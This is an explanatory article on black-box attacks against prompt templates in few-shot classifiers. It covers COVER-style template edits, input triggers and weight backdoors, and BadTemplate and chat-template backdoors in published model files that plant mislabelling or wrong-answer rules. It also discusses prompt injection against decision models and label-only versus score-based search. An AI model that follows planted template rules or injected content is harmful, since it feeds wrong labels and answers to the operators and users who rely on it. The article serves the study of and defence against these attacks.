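# Black-box attacks on prompt templates in few-shot text classification: the threat model and how it differs from white-box attacks

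## Few-shot classification with a hand-written prompt template

A black-box attack on a prompt template makes a text classifier fail by altering the fixed words that surround every input text. The attacker chooses queries and sees only the classifier's answers to them. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and can use them to calculate which alteration will do the most damage. These attacks target a type of classifier that spread from about 2020. Its builder starts with a language model pre-trained on large amounts of general text and rewrites the classification task as a sentence with a gap in it. The model predicts the missing word, which stands for a class. Such a classifier can sort film reviews or filter spam after few-shot adaptation, which uses only a few labelled examples per class. Most tasks in the attack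 studies of 2022 and 2023 used eight or sixteen.

### From a review to a class

The early work used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from Google and Facebook with roughly 110 to 355 million weights in the versions relevant here. Their training was largely masked-word prediction, in which a program replaces some words of a passage with the placeholder [MASK]. The model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden word, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the original word.

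Nothing in that training mentions positive and negative reviews, so the builder supplies a gap whose filling gives the class away:

> Slow to start, but I left the cinema smiling. The sentiment is [MASK].

The words after the review are the template. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2021), a survey that set out much of the vocabulary, defines a template as a string with two slots, one for the input text and one for the answer. If x is the review, T(x) is the review inserted into the template. The wording above comes from *COVER* (Tan, Chen et al., 2023), which uses it to illustrate a black-box attack on templates.

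The model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of possible words, most of which don't indicate a class. A second component, the verbalizer, maps selected words to class labels, here "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.06 and "terrible" 0.02, and spreads the other 0.92 over words such as "mixed" and "clear". The classifier ignores the 0.92 and rescales the rest, so positive gets 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75 and negative gets 0.25. It then chooses the class y with the highest P(y | T(x)), which for this review is positive.

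Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, write the same calculation as a formula. Let h be the list of numbers that the model computes at the [MASK] position, let v(y) be the verbalizer's word for class y, and let w with a word as its subscript be the list of numbers that the model stores for that word. Then

P(y | T(x)) = exp(w_v(y) · h) / Σ_y′ exp(w_v(y′) · h)

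where the sum runs over the classes. The template enters this expression in only one place, through h. In the example "great" beats "terrible" by three to one, which means that (w_great − w_terrible) · h equals the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Any edit to the template that pushes this quantity below zero turns the review negative, though the review itself, the verbalizer and the weights stay exactly as they were.

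A verbalizer can also list several words per class and add up their probabilities. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) let a program choose the words, and its list for positive sentiment included "marvelous" but also "philanthrop".

### Tuning the model through the template

The older way to turn BERT into a classifier is to attach a new layer, called a classification head, and use it instead of the word predictor. The head takes the model's internal summary of the text and outputs a class. Its parameters start as random numbers. Gao and colleagues point out that a two-class head on RoBERTa-large has 2,048 of them, which is a lot to learn from 32 labelled reviews.

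Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the word predictor. The builder wraps each labelled example in the template and adjusts the model's weights to make the right verbalizer word more probable at the gap. This adds no new parameters, and the task closely resembles the model's pre-training. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) introduced the method as Pattern-Exploiting Training, where "pattern" means the template. The full method tuned several models with different templates, used them to label a stock of unlabelled text, and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. LM-BFF, from Gao and colleagues, dropped the unlabelled text and used only a few annotated examples.

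A model can also classify text without any change to its weights. It receives the template and the text, perhaps preceded by some solved examples. Gao and colleagues compared all of these methods on RoBERTa-large. The table gives the accuracies on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two classes, and on SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

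| Use of RoBERTa-large | SST-2 (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, template only | 83.6 | 49.5 |
| Frozen, template and 32 solved examples in the input | 84.8 | 47.1 |
| Classification head, 16 examples per class | 81.4 | 48.4 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, 16 examples per class | 92.7 | 77.2 |
| Classification head, full training set | 95.0 | 92.6 |

On film reviews, a model given 32 labelled examples and the template "It was [MASK]" scores within about two points of one trained on the whole data set. On the harder task, the gap is fifteen points. Most of the victim models in the template attacks are tuned with a template that stays in place for every later prediction. Tan and colleagues tuned theirs on 8 examples per class.

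### Manual templates, searched templates and learned vectors

"The sentiment is [MASK]" is a manual template, written by a person in readable English. Programs can also search for templates. Shin and colleagues used the model's gradients to do this, and their best template for film reviews on a frozen RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally [MASK]" after the review. It reached 91.4% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 85.2% for the readable "this movie was [MASK]". Gao and colleagues instead used a second language model to propose templates, and got readable ones such as "A [MASK] one."

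Another family of prompts uses vectors instead of words. The builder puts a few vectors where the template's words would go and trains them directly, as if they were weights. These vectors correspond to no text, and Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* that commercial prediction services accept only text, so nobody can send them a learned vector. The difference also matters for attacks, because someone with access to a manual template can damage it by editing its text, for example by splitting "sentiment" in two or adding a word.

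### Why the template counts for more when examples are few

Schick and Schütze use restaurant reviews to show how a few labelled examples can leave a task ambiguous. One review praises a pizza, and another, with a different label, says that better sushi costs half as much. The labels could separate the reviews by food, by praise and complaint, or by whether they mention prices. Without a description of the task, a reader cannot tell how to label a third review that calls the pizza average and not worth the price. A template can work as such a description. In their experiments with ten labelled examples in total, a classification head did no better than chance. Models tuned through templates did far better, but their accuracy depended on the wording. On Yelp reviews, the best template gave 52.4% accuracy and the worst 39.6%.

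In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) trained RoBERTa-large 1,892 times, with heads and with templates, on growing amounts of data. To match the template, the head needed about 3,500 extra examples on MNLI, another sentence-pair task, and about 280 on the much smaller RTE. The template did worse than the head on one task, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The template's advantage also shrinks with more data, and Gao and colleagues found that on SNLI the head caught up at around 256 examples per class.

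Several results suggest that few-shot classifiers may depend less on their templates than the evidence so far implies, and that a damaged template may therefore do less harm. Le Scao and Rush found that the choice among sensible templates usually mattered less than the random seed of the training run. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tuned models with templates that contained an irrelevant sentence, and these did as well as models tuned with proper instructions at any number of examples. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) removed the template's words, leaving only the text and a [MASK]. With 16 training examples per class, their models stayed competitive on many tasks, although RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.6% to 83.8%. They conclude that the prompt is extremely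 important only for models without fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues found that even the verbalizer's words could be unrelated to the labels. A model they tuned to answer "cat" for positive reviews and "dog" for negative ones scored 91.5%.

These findings are solid, I think, for the question they address, but it is a different question from the attacker's.

Each study tuned a separate model for each template, so the weights could adapt to the words around the text. An attacker changes the template after tuning. Although a model could have learned to work with "cat" and "dog", or with no template at all, it has learned to work with one particular string, so these results don't show that it would tolerate a later change. Even when the weights can adapt, small edits sometimes reduce accuracy substantially. On SNLI, Gao and colleagues lost one point by changing a question mark to a full stop and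 more than eleven by moving the gap to the end.

### The attack, stated formally

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what a model receives, made so that the model's output will be wrong. In a template attack the change falls on the template. Tan and colleagues state the problem for a text x whose true class is y*. The clean template T gives the right answer:

argmax_y P(y | T(x)) = y*

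The attacker looks for an altered template T′ that gives a wrong one:

argmax_y P(y | T′(x)) ≠ y*

Here argmax_y means "the class y for which the following quantity is largest". Tan and colleagues try several alterations, one of which adds a negative word after the verb, so that the running example ends in "The sentiment is little [MASK]". If, again with invented figures, "great" now drops to 0.01 and "terrible" rises to 0.03, the positive class falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the classifier labels a favorable review negative. The first condition excludes mistakes that the classifier would have made without the attack. Neither condition limits how much T′ may differ from T.

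The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen et al., 2022) defines it this way for attacks that insert short phrases into the text. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right and the attack makes it misclassify 450 of those, the success rate is 50%. Accuracy over all 1,000 reviews falls from 90% to 45% if the other 100 stay wrong.

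### The same arrangement with a large model

Masked-word classifiers remain in use. *It's All in The [MASK] (2025)* describes one built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. After fine-tuning, it matched or beat classification heads on a range of benchmarks. Cost is one reason to keep using small models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-type models that had ordinary classification heads with prompts sent to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models were competitive and often more accurate, with a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

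But many builders now write an instruction, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", append the text and send both to a large general-purpose model. The instruction serves as the template, and the list of permitted labels, together with the code that looks for them in the reply, replaces the verbalizer. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested models of 3 to 13 billion parameters this way in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* and read the answers with two methods. The first compares the probabilities of the label words, much as with BERT. The second lets the model write freely and searches the text for a label; if it finds none, or more than one, the input gets no class. With the second method, an altered instruction can therefore make the classifier fail without steering it to the opposite class.

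The effect of wording depends on how much the prompt spells out. Pecher and colleagues wrote ten bare prompts and ten full instructions for each task. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by an average of 20 to 30 points across the bare prompts and 2 or 3 across the full instructions. On text classification tasks, the instructions helped less consistently, and on news topics they did worse than the bare prompts. Adding two solved examples per class to the prompt helped most reliably. The bare prompts often gave the label words tiny probabilities, so the classification depended on differences between numbers even smaller than the 0.06 and 0.02 in the film review.

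These experiments come closer to an attacker's situation than the 2021 comparisons do, because the weights stay fixed while the wording changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives another example, in which large models judge which of two answers is better. Two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, a rough figure because it comes from only ten questions and two judges. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that templates contributed more to the models' output scores than the questions inside them. These studies measure the effect of well-meaning people phrasing the same request differently, whereas an attacker can search for the most harmful phrasing.

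## What the attacker can change: template, input or model

An attacker who has found a harmful phrasing still needs a way to insert it into the model's input. Write access describes which parts of a system the attacker can alter: the input text, the template, the training data or the weights. It is separate from read access, which covers what the attacker can observe. "Black-box" and "white-box" describe only read access, so two black-box attacks can require very different write access.

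### Four attacks on one review

Take the favorable review again, "Slow to start, but I left the cinema smiling", with the template "The sentiment is [MASK]".

In a template attack, the attacker changes the template, for example to "The sentiment is little [MASK]", and leaves the review unchanged. If the altered template stays in place, it is applied to every later review, including ones the attacker has never seen.

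An attacker can instead insert a trigger into the input. The template stays intact and the review becomes "Slow to start, but I left the cinema smiling. cf", where "cf" stands for a short string that happens to push the model toward "terrible". Anyone who can submit a review can insert a trigger. The weakness is already in the model, so the attacker only has to find it. AToP, an attack from 2022, finds triggers using gradients on the pre-trained model, before anyone has tuned it.

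A classifier with a backdoor in its weights may receive exactly the same text, including "cf", as one without a backdoor. The difference is that the attacker has already trained the model to predict "terrible" when the text contains "cf". This requires access to the weights or the training data. BToP, the companion attack to AToP, puts its backdoor in the pre-trained model, and the backdoor remains after few-shot tuning.

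An attacker can put a backdoor in the template without changing the model's weights. For example, if the operator's instruction is "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", the attacker can add a rule that any review containing "cf" is negative. The model still labels other reviews as usual.

Three of these attacks use "cf", so they are easy to confuse. Restoring the original template removes a template backdoor, and restoring the original weights removes a weight backdoor. If "cf" still works after both are restored, it is a plain input trigger. COVER is the same kind of attack as the "little [MASK]" example. Its altered template contains no hidden trigger, although Tan and colleagues call it "poisoned", a word that usually refers to tampered training data.

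### Who could alter the template?

The template normally belongs to whoever runs the classifier, and someone who posts a film review never sees it. Tan and colleagues start from a "publicly released" model already tuned for a task. An attacker can study a released model on their own computer, but this doesn't let them edit the template in someone else's copy.

An operator can damage a template by accident. Several of COVER's alterations look like typing errors, such as a space in the middle of "sentiment". A slip made before tuning matters less, since the weights can adapt to it. It is more dangerous when someone copies the finished template from the training script into the live service. Even then, the same slip applies to every review, and a check on a few dozen labelled reviews would probably expose a serious drop in accuracy. Unlike an accident, COVER tries different alterations for each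 text until one changes the label.

Builders also copy prompts from other people. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, use "template layer" to mean the files between a user and a model. These are the wrapper, which is code that builds the prompt and formats the reply, and the settings that the wrapper reads. Their attacker publishes a tampered wrapper through a model repository, an example notebook or a third-party package. They argue that operators routinely verify a model's weights but leave these text files weakly protected. In their demonstration on fifteen language and vision-language systems, a hidden condition makes the wrapper change the reply after the model has produced it. The condition depends on a secret key that somebody must supply to the running system, which an attacker who only publishes files may be unable to do. Simpler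 tampering would avoid that problem, so the route is plausible, at least against models that nobody tunes after copying the template.

People who download a conversational model also download its chat template, usually without reading it. This short program turns a conversation into a single string in the format the model learned in training, and marks which words come from the operator, the user and the model. That string includes the operator's classification instruction, so anyone who edits the chat template can add words around the instruction without changing the operator's code. BERT and RoBERTa, the models that COVER attacked, have no chat template.

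Real attackers have used this route. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found five malicious models with 2,428 total downloads. Two had a Windows trojan at the end of the model file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a November 26 update changed their chat templates so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the trojan. The other three carried hidden instructions for coding agents. All five were offline at Hugging Face by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another distributor. None of the five was designed to change a classifier's labels. The low count also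 suggests that the practice is rare, at least in forms the scan could recognize.

The remaining attacker is an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares the access that different attacks need and notes that changing an operator's system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of a conversation, requires control of the deployment. An employee may well have that control, but would also have easier options. Swapping two entries in the verbalizer, so that "great" means negative, reverses every label at once and needs no search. Editing the template would appeal mainly to someone who wants sabotage to look like a mistake.

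A programming mistake can give outsiders similar access. GitHub's *System prompt injection*, a rule for its automatic code scanner, flags programs that put users' text into the system prompt and rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. An attacker who finds such a flaw can add whole sentences to the prompt, so they probably wouldn't limit themselves to misplacing a letter.

### Security threat or stress test

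A template attack can be a security threat only if someone is able to change the template, gains from wrong labels, and has no simpler way to get them. COVER also requires access while the service runs, because its rules alter the template before each prediction and a different alteration may succeed on each review. The adversary would have to intercept the template before it reaches the model, try altered versions on each incoming review, and read the resulting labels. An adversary with that access would usually find it easier to change the label itself.

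The same experiment can also test robustness, with no adversary involved. The tester owns the classifier, has labelled texts, and wants to know how much the predictions depend on exact wording. For this purpose, the alterations should resemble the bad wording that people actually produce. Six of COVER's ten rules would pass for typing errors, but adding "sad" before and after the template would not. The search also looks for a harmful alteration, whereas an operator's slip is a single random one, so COVER's success rates overstate the damage to expect from ordinary errors.

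Tan and colleagues clearly intend the security reading, since they write about attackers and "serious security concerns" and present their search as imitating real malicious attacks. The journal extension, *Exploring the vulnerability of black-box adversarial attack on prompt-based learning* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), repeats the phrase about security concerns. But the COVER paper doesn't identify who could access the template or how. Its experiments support the robustness reading, with the reservation about realistic errors. They would support the security reading only if someone identified an attacker with access to the template.

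### Backdoors in chat templates

An attacker could plausibly distribute tampered model files, and two groups tested such attacks in 2026. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers text classification. The attacker publishes a model, or only its tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model and also carries the chat template. The attacker leaves the weights and training data unchanged but uses the chat template to add a rule to the system prompt that texts containing a chosen word get a chosen label. A second version uses an ordinary sentence as the trigger. The victim, unaware of the rule, supplies a normal classification instruction and four labelled examples per class.

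Wang and colleagues tested six open models and three closed ones on five data sets, which cover film reviews (SST-2), text messages that may be spam, news topics (AG News), Amazon product categories, and fourteen kinds of entity, such as companies and villages (DBPedia). Outsiders cannot edit a closed model's tokenizer, so for those three models the researchers put the rule in the system prompt. The closed-model results therefore measure how reliably the models apply a planted rule, but don't show that anyone could plant one in those services.

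In their success rates, Wang and colleagues count every triggered text that receives the attacker's label, including texts that already belonged to that class. A rule that has no effect therefore scores about 50% when there are two equally common classes. The table gives their results for the single-word trigger on four of the nine models.

| Success rate (%) | Film reviews | Spam | News | Amazon | DBPedia |
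|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 30.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 98.8 | 76.5 | 46.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 35.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 |

On film reviews, the rule had no effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B includes reviews that were already in the target class; if those kept their labels, the rule changed about 78% of the others. Results varied widely among open models, and Mistral-Small with the sentence trigger scored 5.7% on Amazon products, below the score expected if the rule had no effect. The three closed models scored between 91% and 100% on every data set with both triggers. Accuracy on texts without the trigger usually changed by no more than a few points, although Mistral-Small's fell from 77% to 52% on spam.

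Fogel and colleagues used factual questions instead of classification questions, but they built their experiment more carefully. Their attacker takes a legitimate model in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the chat template into one file, alters the template and republishes the file. The victim is a developer who downloads it and assumes the template is the original. The altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible wrong answers whenever the trigger appeared, which was an ordinary request for precision that users would make themselves.

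Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen open models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with a clean or tampered template and with or without the trigger. They asked each model 500 questions per combination. With the tampered template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed it by less than two points on average. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly. Models that followed instructions more faithfully tended to be easier to exploit, though Fogel and colleagues do not claim this relationship is causal.

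Platform scanning caught neither attack. Fogel and colleagues uploaded tampered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners look for malware signatures, unsafe loading code and similar dangers, but not for false instructions in plain text. A completed scan raised no flag. Wang and colleagues report the same failure. They also asked GPT-4o to inspect 40 tampered templates five times each, and it missed 35 of them all five times. It flagged no clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about what a current model would miss.

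A more direct defense is to compare a downloaded template with the one its original publisher released. Fogel and colleagues wrote a tool for this, but they warn that it also flags every legitimate customization. By their count for April 2026, however, about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, few enough for people to review. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, replied that users must decide which models to trust.

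### Why search for odd wording at all?

In the BadTemplate attack, the attacker writes a wrong rule into the prompt template, and a capable model applies it. This requires no gradients, probabilities or search. Wang and colleagues compared it with a subtler method, in which the attacker adds mislabelled examples containing the trigger to the prompt. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-70B, three such examples had a success rate of 52%, barely above the level expected if the attack had no effect, while the stated rule reached 99.6%. If a model follows instructions well, an attacker who can edit the template has almost no need to see the model's gradients or probabilities, so the difference between black-box and white-box attacks hardly matters.

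Searching for a damaging phrase still makes sense against a model such as RoBERTa, which fills gaps in text and does not follow instructions. An added sentence about how to label reviews would influence RoBERTa only through the associations of its words, much as "little" does before the gap, so the attacker has to find out which words shift the prediction between "great" and "terrible". Phi-3.5-mini's result on film reviews suggests that searching can sometimes make sense against a small conversational model too.

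A search may also be worthwhile when the change has to look innocent. Someone reading the template would notice an instruction to mislabel reviews but might overlook a doubled letter. If the doubled letter ruins most predictions, however, the next accuracy check would reveal the problem. An instruction that applies only when a rare trigger appears barely affects ordinary accuracy, so routine testing can miss it, though someone reading the template would see it. An attacker therefore has to judge whether the template is more likely to be read or tested for accuracy.

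### When outsiders can touch only the content

For most classifiers, the realistic attacker writes the review and cannot edit the template. This separation is weaker in large general-purpose models, which receive the operator's instruction and the review as one stream of text. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that such models have no structural way to tell an administrator's guidelines from other input. A reviewer can therefore write a sentence that works as if it were part of the template. This attack, called prompt injection, gives someone who can alter only the input some of the power of template access.

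Typed decision models, a newer kind of system, take the developer's question and the permitted answers in one field and the text to judge in another, and return a probability for each answer. The first commercial example is TypeSafe's Jev. In *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), the attacker can add words to the text but cannot change the question, like someone who sends an email or publishes a web page. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker to know the question as well. In its banking example, a malicious customer knows that the model must decide whether to approve a transfer, but can alter only the request.

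Separate fields keep outsiders away from the template, but the content can still cause wrong decisions. *JevBreak (2026)* reports an attack on seven decision models that left the question, the answers and the original evidence unchanged and appended text that claimed authority and asserted an answer. The attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 31.6% to 99.4% of attempts on decisions that were previously correct, depending on the model. *Nudge the Judge (2026)*, a study of real applications built on Jev, counts 1,853 flipped decisions and classes 1,827 of them as potentially unsafe for the application's next step.

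Separating the developer's question from the content does not protect against a malicious supplier either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues planted a backdoor in NanoJev, a small local model of the same type, by corrupting 5% of its training records. The backdoor responds to a trigger in the content, and the developer's question stays unchanged.

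## What the attacker can see: labels, probabilities or gradients

An attacker who can edit a template still has to find an edit that works, and the difficulty depends on what the attacker sees after each attempt. Each level of read access gives the attacker a different function to call with an altered template T′ and a text x.

### The ladder of read access

The table lists four such functions, from the least informative to the most. The last column gives the result for the film review with its original template.

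| Function | Returns | For the film review |
|---|---|---|
| label(T′, x) | The predicted class | Positive |
| scores(T′, x) | The predicted class and the probability of each class | Positive, 0.75 against 0.25 |
| words(T′, x) | The full output distribution, meaning the probability of every vocabulary word at the gap | "great" 0.06, "terrible" 0.02, and tens of thousands more |
| gradient(T′, x) | How fast the right class's probability changes with each number that represents a template word | 1,024 slopes per word in RoBERTa-large |

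An attack that uses only label() is label-only, and one that uses scores() is score-based. Both are black-box, as is an attack that uses words(), because all three functions return model outputs. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so an attack that uses gradients is white-box.

An attacker who knows the verbalizer can calculate class probabilities from word probabilities, but not the reverse. If "great" had probability 0.6 and "terrible" 0.2, the classifier would report 0.75 (0.6/0.8) for positive. An attacker who sees only the 0.75 can't tell whether an edit has made both label words unlikely, which matters when the classifier searches a free-text reply for a label. Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely classes. With two classes this restriction hides nothing, because the probabilities sum to 1.

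Gradients save the attacker many queries. If a template has five replaceable words and the vocabulary has 50,000, there are 250,000 possible single-word replacements, and a score-based attacker needs a query for each one they test. A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of all of them from one gradient calculation and then test the most promising. *PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for harmful templates this way and describes its method as a white-box attack that needs all the model's parameters. Someone who holds the weights can also call the other three functions on their own computer as often as they like, without paying for queries or being noticed.

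In a fifth case, the attacker has the gradients of a different model, a surrogate, and hopes that attacks that work on it will also work on the victim. The gradients are exact for the surrogate but may not match the victim's. AToP searches for its triggers this way. Its attacker has the public RoBERTa-large but no access to the tuned classifier, its task or its training data. The search is white-box with respect to RoBERTa-large, but it requires less access to the victim than a label-only attack because it never calls even label().

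Triggers work less well the more the victim model differs from the model used to find them. One set of triggers that Xu and colleagues found on RoBERTa-large had an average success rate of 50.2% on IMDB film reviews when the victims were also tuned from RoBERTa-large, and 14.2% when they were tuned from BERT-large. On SST-2, also film reviews, the rate fell only from 57.8% to 47.6%. In all four cases, success rates varied widely between templates.

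### Label-only and score-based search

In an invented example, the clean template classifies a review as positive with probability 0.95, and an attacker makes three cumulative edits to the template. P(positive) falls to 0.93 after the first edit, 0.61 after the second and 0.48 after the third, which changes the prediction to negative.

A score-based attacker learns from each edit. The first edit barely changed the score, so the attacker can drop it. The second caused most of the change, so it is worth building on. A label-only attacker sees only "positive", "positive", "negative". After the second edit, they have no sign that they are close to changing the label, and might well discard that edit and start again.

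A label-only attacker can need far more queries than a score-based one. If there are 100 candidate edits at each step and only one sequence of three flips the label, a label-only attacker may have to try all 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 sequences. A score-based attacker can test 100 edits, keep the one that lowers the label's probability most, and repeat this twice, for 300 queries in total. This works only if each edit in the winning sequence is also the one that lowers the probability most at its step. If harmful templates are common, the label-only attacker doesn't need probabilities. When one in fifty works, random guessing takes about fifty tries.

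With C classes, one label gives the attacker at most log2(C) bits of information. That is one bit for positive or negative, two for the four topics of AG News, and about 3.8 for the fourteen classes of DBPedia. A label gives that much only if the attacker considers every class equally likely beforehand. If one edit in twenty flips a two-class prediction, the attacker can usually predict the label, and the average query yields about 0.29 bits. A probability rounded to three decimals can take 1,001 values, so it could give almost ten bits, though many of them may be of no use to the attacker.

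Noise can also hide some of those bits. Jev, the commercial decision model, gives slightly different numbers each time it receives the same request. Liu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on the emails they attacked, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.93 would be indistinguishable from noise. Even an apparent label flip may be chance, so their attack repeats the query three times and accepts the flip only if at least two repeats agree.

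A label-only attacker can build a rough score by counting errors. If they apply the same altered template to 32 reviews with known classes and 11 are misclassified, their score is 11, and it can rise or fall with the next edit. This takes 32 queries instead of one, and it helps only when a single alteration is meant for many texts. *TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this method. Its attack queries a model with a few labelled texts to search for a trigger and for a prompt that makes the trigger more effective. When the model returns no probabilities, the attack assigns 1 to the predicted class and 0 to the others, then adds up the results as before. This lowered the average success rate by only about one point.

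### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from attacks on image classifiers, and "black-box" changed its meaning there within about two years.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) limits the attacker to sending images to a remote classifier and reading the labels it assigns. Papernot and colleagues chose this restriction because real attackers see labels more often than probabilities, even though labels carry less information. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, they collected a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and had the classifier label them. They trained a substitute network on those labels, used its gradients to create new images in the directions where its output changed fastest, and had the classifier label those too. After several rounds, they attacked the substitute with ordinary white-box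 methods and sent the resulting images to the real classifier. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them.

The follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended this to other kinds of classifier. Neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every type of victim in the study except decision trees. At this stage, a black-box attack was largely a way to obtain a surrogate.

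*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the name "decision-based" for the label-only case and described it as mostly neglected. Its Boundary Attack needs no surrogate model. It moves along the border between images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong, and uses each decision to determine which side it is on.

By 2018 the default had moved from labels to probabilities. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) defines black-box access as the ability to submit any input and receive the probabilities of all classes. It also introduces three more restrictive settings, which it describes as closer to real services. In the query-limited setting, the attacker can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes, as with Google's Cloud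 Vision service. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees labels without scores, as with the tags in Google Photos.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked a classifier of everyday photographs in all three settings. Each time, they tried to make it output a specific wrong class by changing the image too little for people to notice easily.

| Setting | Success rate (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Query-limited, all probabilities | 99.2 | 11,550 |
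| Partial information, top class and its probability | 93.6 | 49,624 |
| Label-only, top class | 90 | 2,700,000 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attacker sees one number beside the label. Without that number, the attack needed about 54 times as many queries. This factor should not be applied to templates, because the attacks in these rows change pixels by tiny amounts and estimate a gradient from the responses, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts. A template attacker also usually accepts any wrong class, and no rule limits how much of the template may change.

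More information doesn't guarantee a better attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and introduces a new one for the setting where only the top few scores are visible. The new attack beat every earlier attack designed for that setting but did worse than the best label-only attacks. An attacker who sees scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the result reflects how much more researchers had studied label-only attacks. Suya and colleagues also found papers that claimed to beat older methods but had given those methods less information than their own.

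Papers still define "black-box" differently. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call an attack "gray-box" if the attacker can observe the model's responses. Their typical example is an attack guided by output probabilities. They reserve "black-box" for attackers who have only input access. Their own attack optimizes its text on a surrogate model without querying the victim. By their definitions, FlipJev, which Liu and colleagues built to attack Jev and call black-box, would be gray-box.

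### Which rung COVER stands on

The meaning of "black-box" shifts in the same way within the COVER paper. In the introduction, Tan and colleagues write that in a black-box attack "only the output distribution of the model is needed", which is the 2018 sense. In the method section, they write that their attack works without the model's gradient, score, structure or parameters. If "score" means the class probabilities, as it usually does, the second description is stricter than the first.

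The algorithm needs only the predicted labels. After each alteration, it checks only whether the predicted class differs from the true one. It never compares two probabilities or keeps an edit because it brought the prediction closer to flipping. It also counts how often each template has worked and tries the most successful ones first on the next text, but it can do this from labels alone.

COVER therefore needs only the predicted labels, the least access of the three levels. The sentence in the introduction is best read as a loose description of black-box attacks in general, not as an extra requirement of COVER. A fair comparison with a score-based attack would credit COVER for working with less information.

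### What "black-box" leaves unsaid

Calling an attack black-box means it needs no weights or gradients, but four other requirements can matter just as much.

The attacker may also need to know the template and the verbalizer. COVER's attacker must know the template word for word, since one rule inserts "little" after the verb and another moves the gap. They don't need the verbalizer, because the service has already turned the model's word into a class. FlipJev's attacker writes only the content, but to run the search they must send Jev a question and read the probabilities. The sender of an email doesn't normally see the response that the recipient's software receives. They would have to open their own account and reproduce the question, or guess at it and hope that the result carries over.

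COVER also needs the true class of every text it attacks, to tell whether the attack succeeded. An attacker without the true classes could try to change whatever the clean template predicts, but with two classes, changing a wrong prediction corrects it. The classifiers attacked in Tan and colleagues' experiments averaged 83% accuracy on SST-2, so for about 17 of every 100 reviews, this attacker would be trying to change a prediction that was already wrong.

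"Few-shot" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to the labelled examples available to the victim or to the attacker. In COVER, the victim is tuned on eight examples per class, and the attacker uses none of them. In TrojLLM, the attacker has sixteen per class. In PromptAttack, the attacker has 24,000 labelled texts in the main experiments and still has 100 per class in what Shi and colleagues call the few-shot case.

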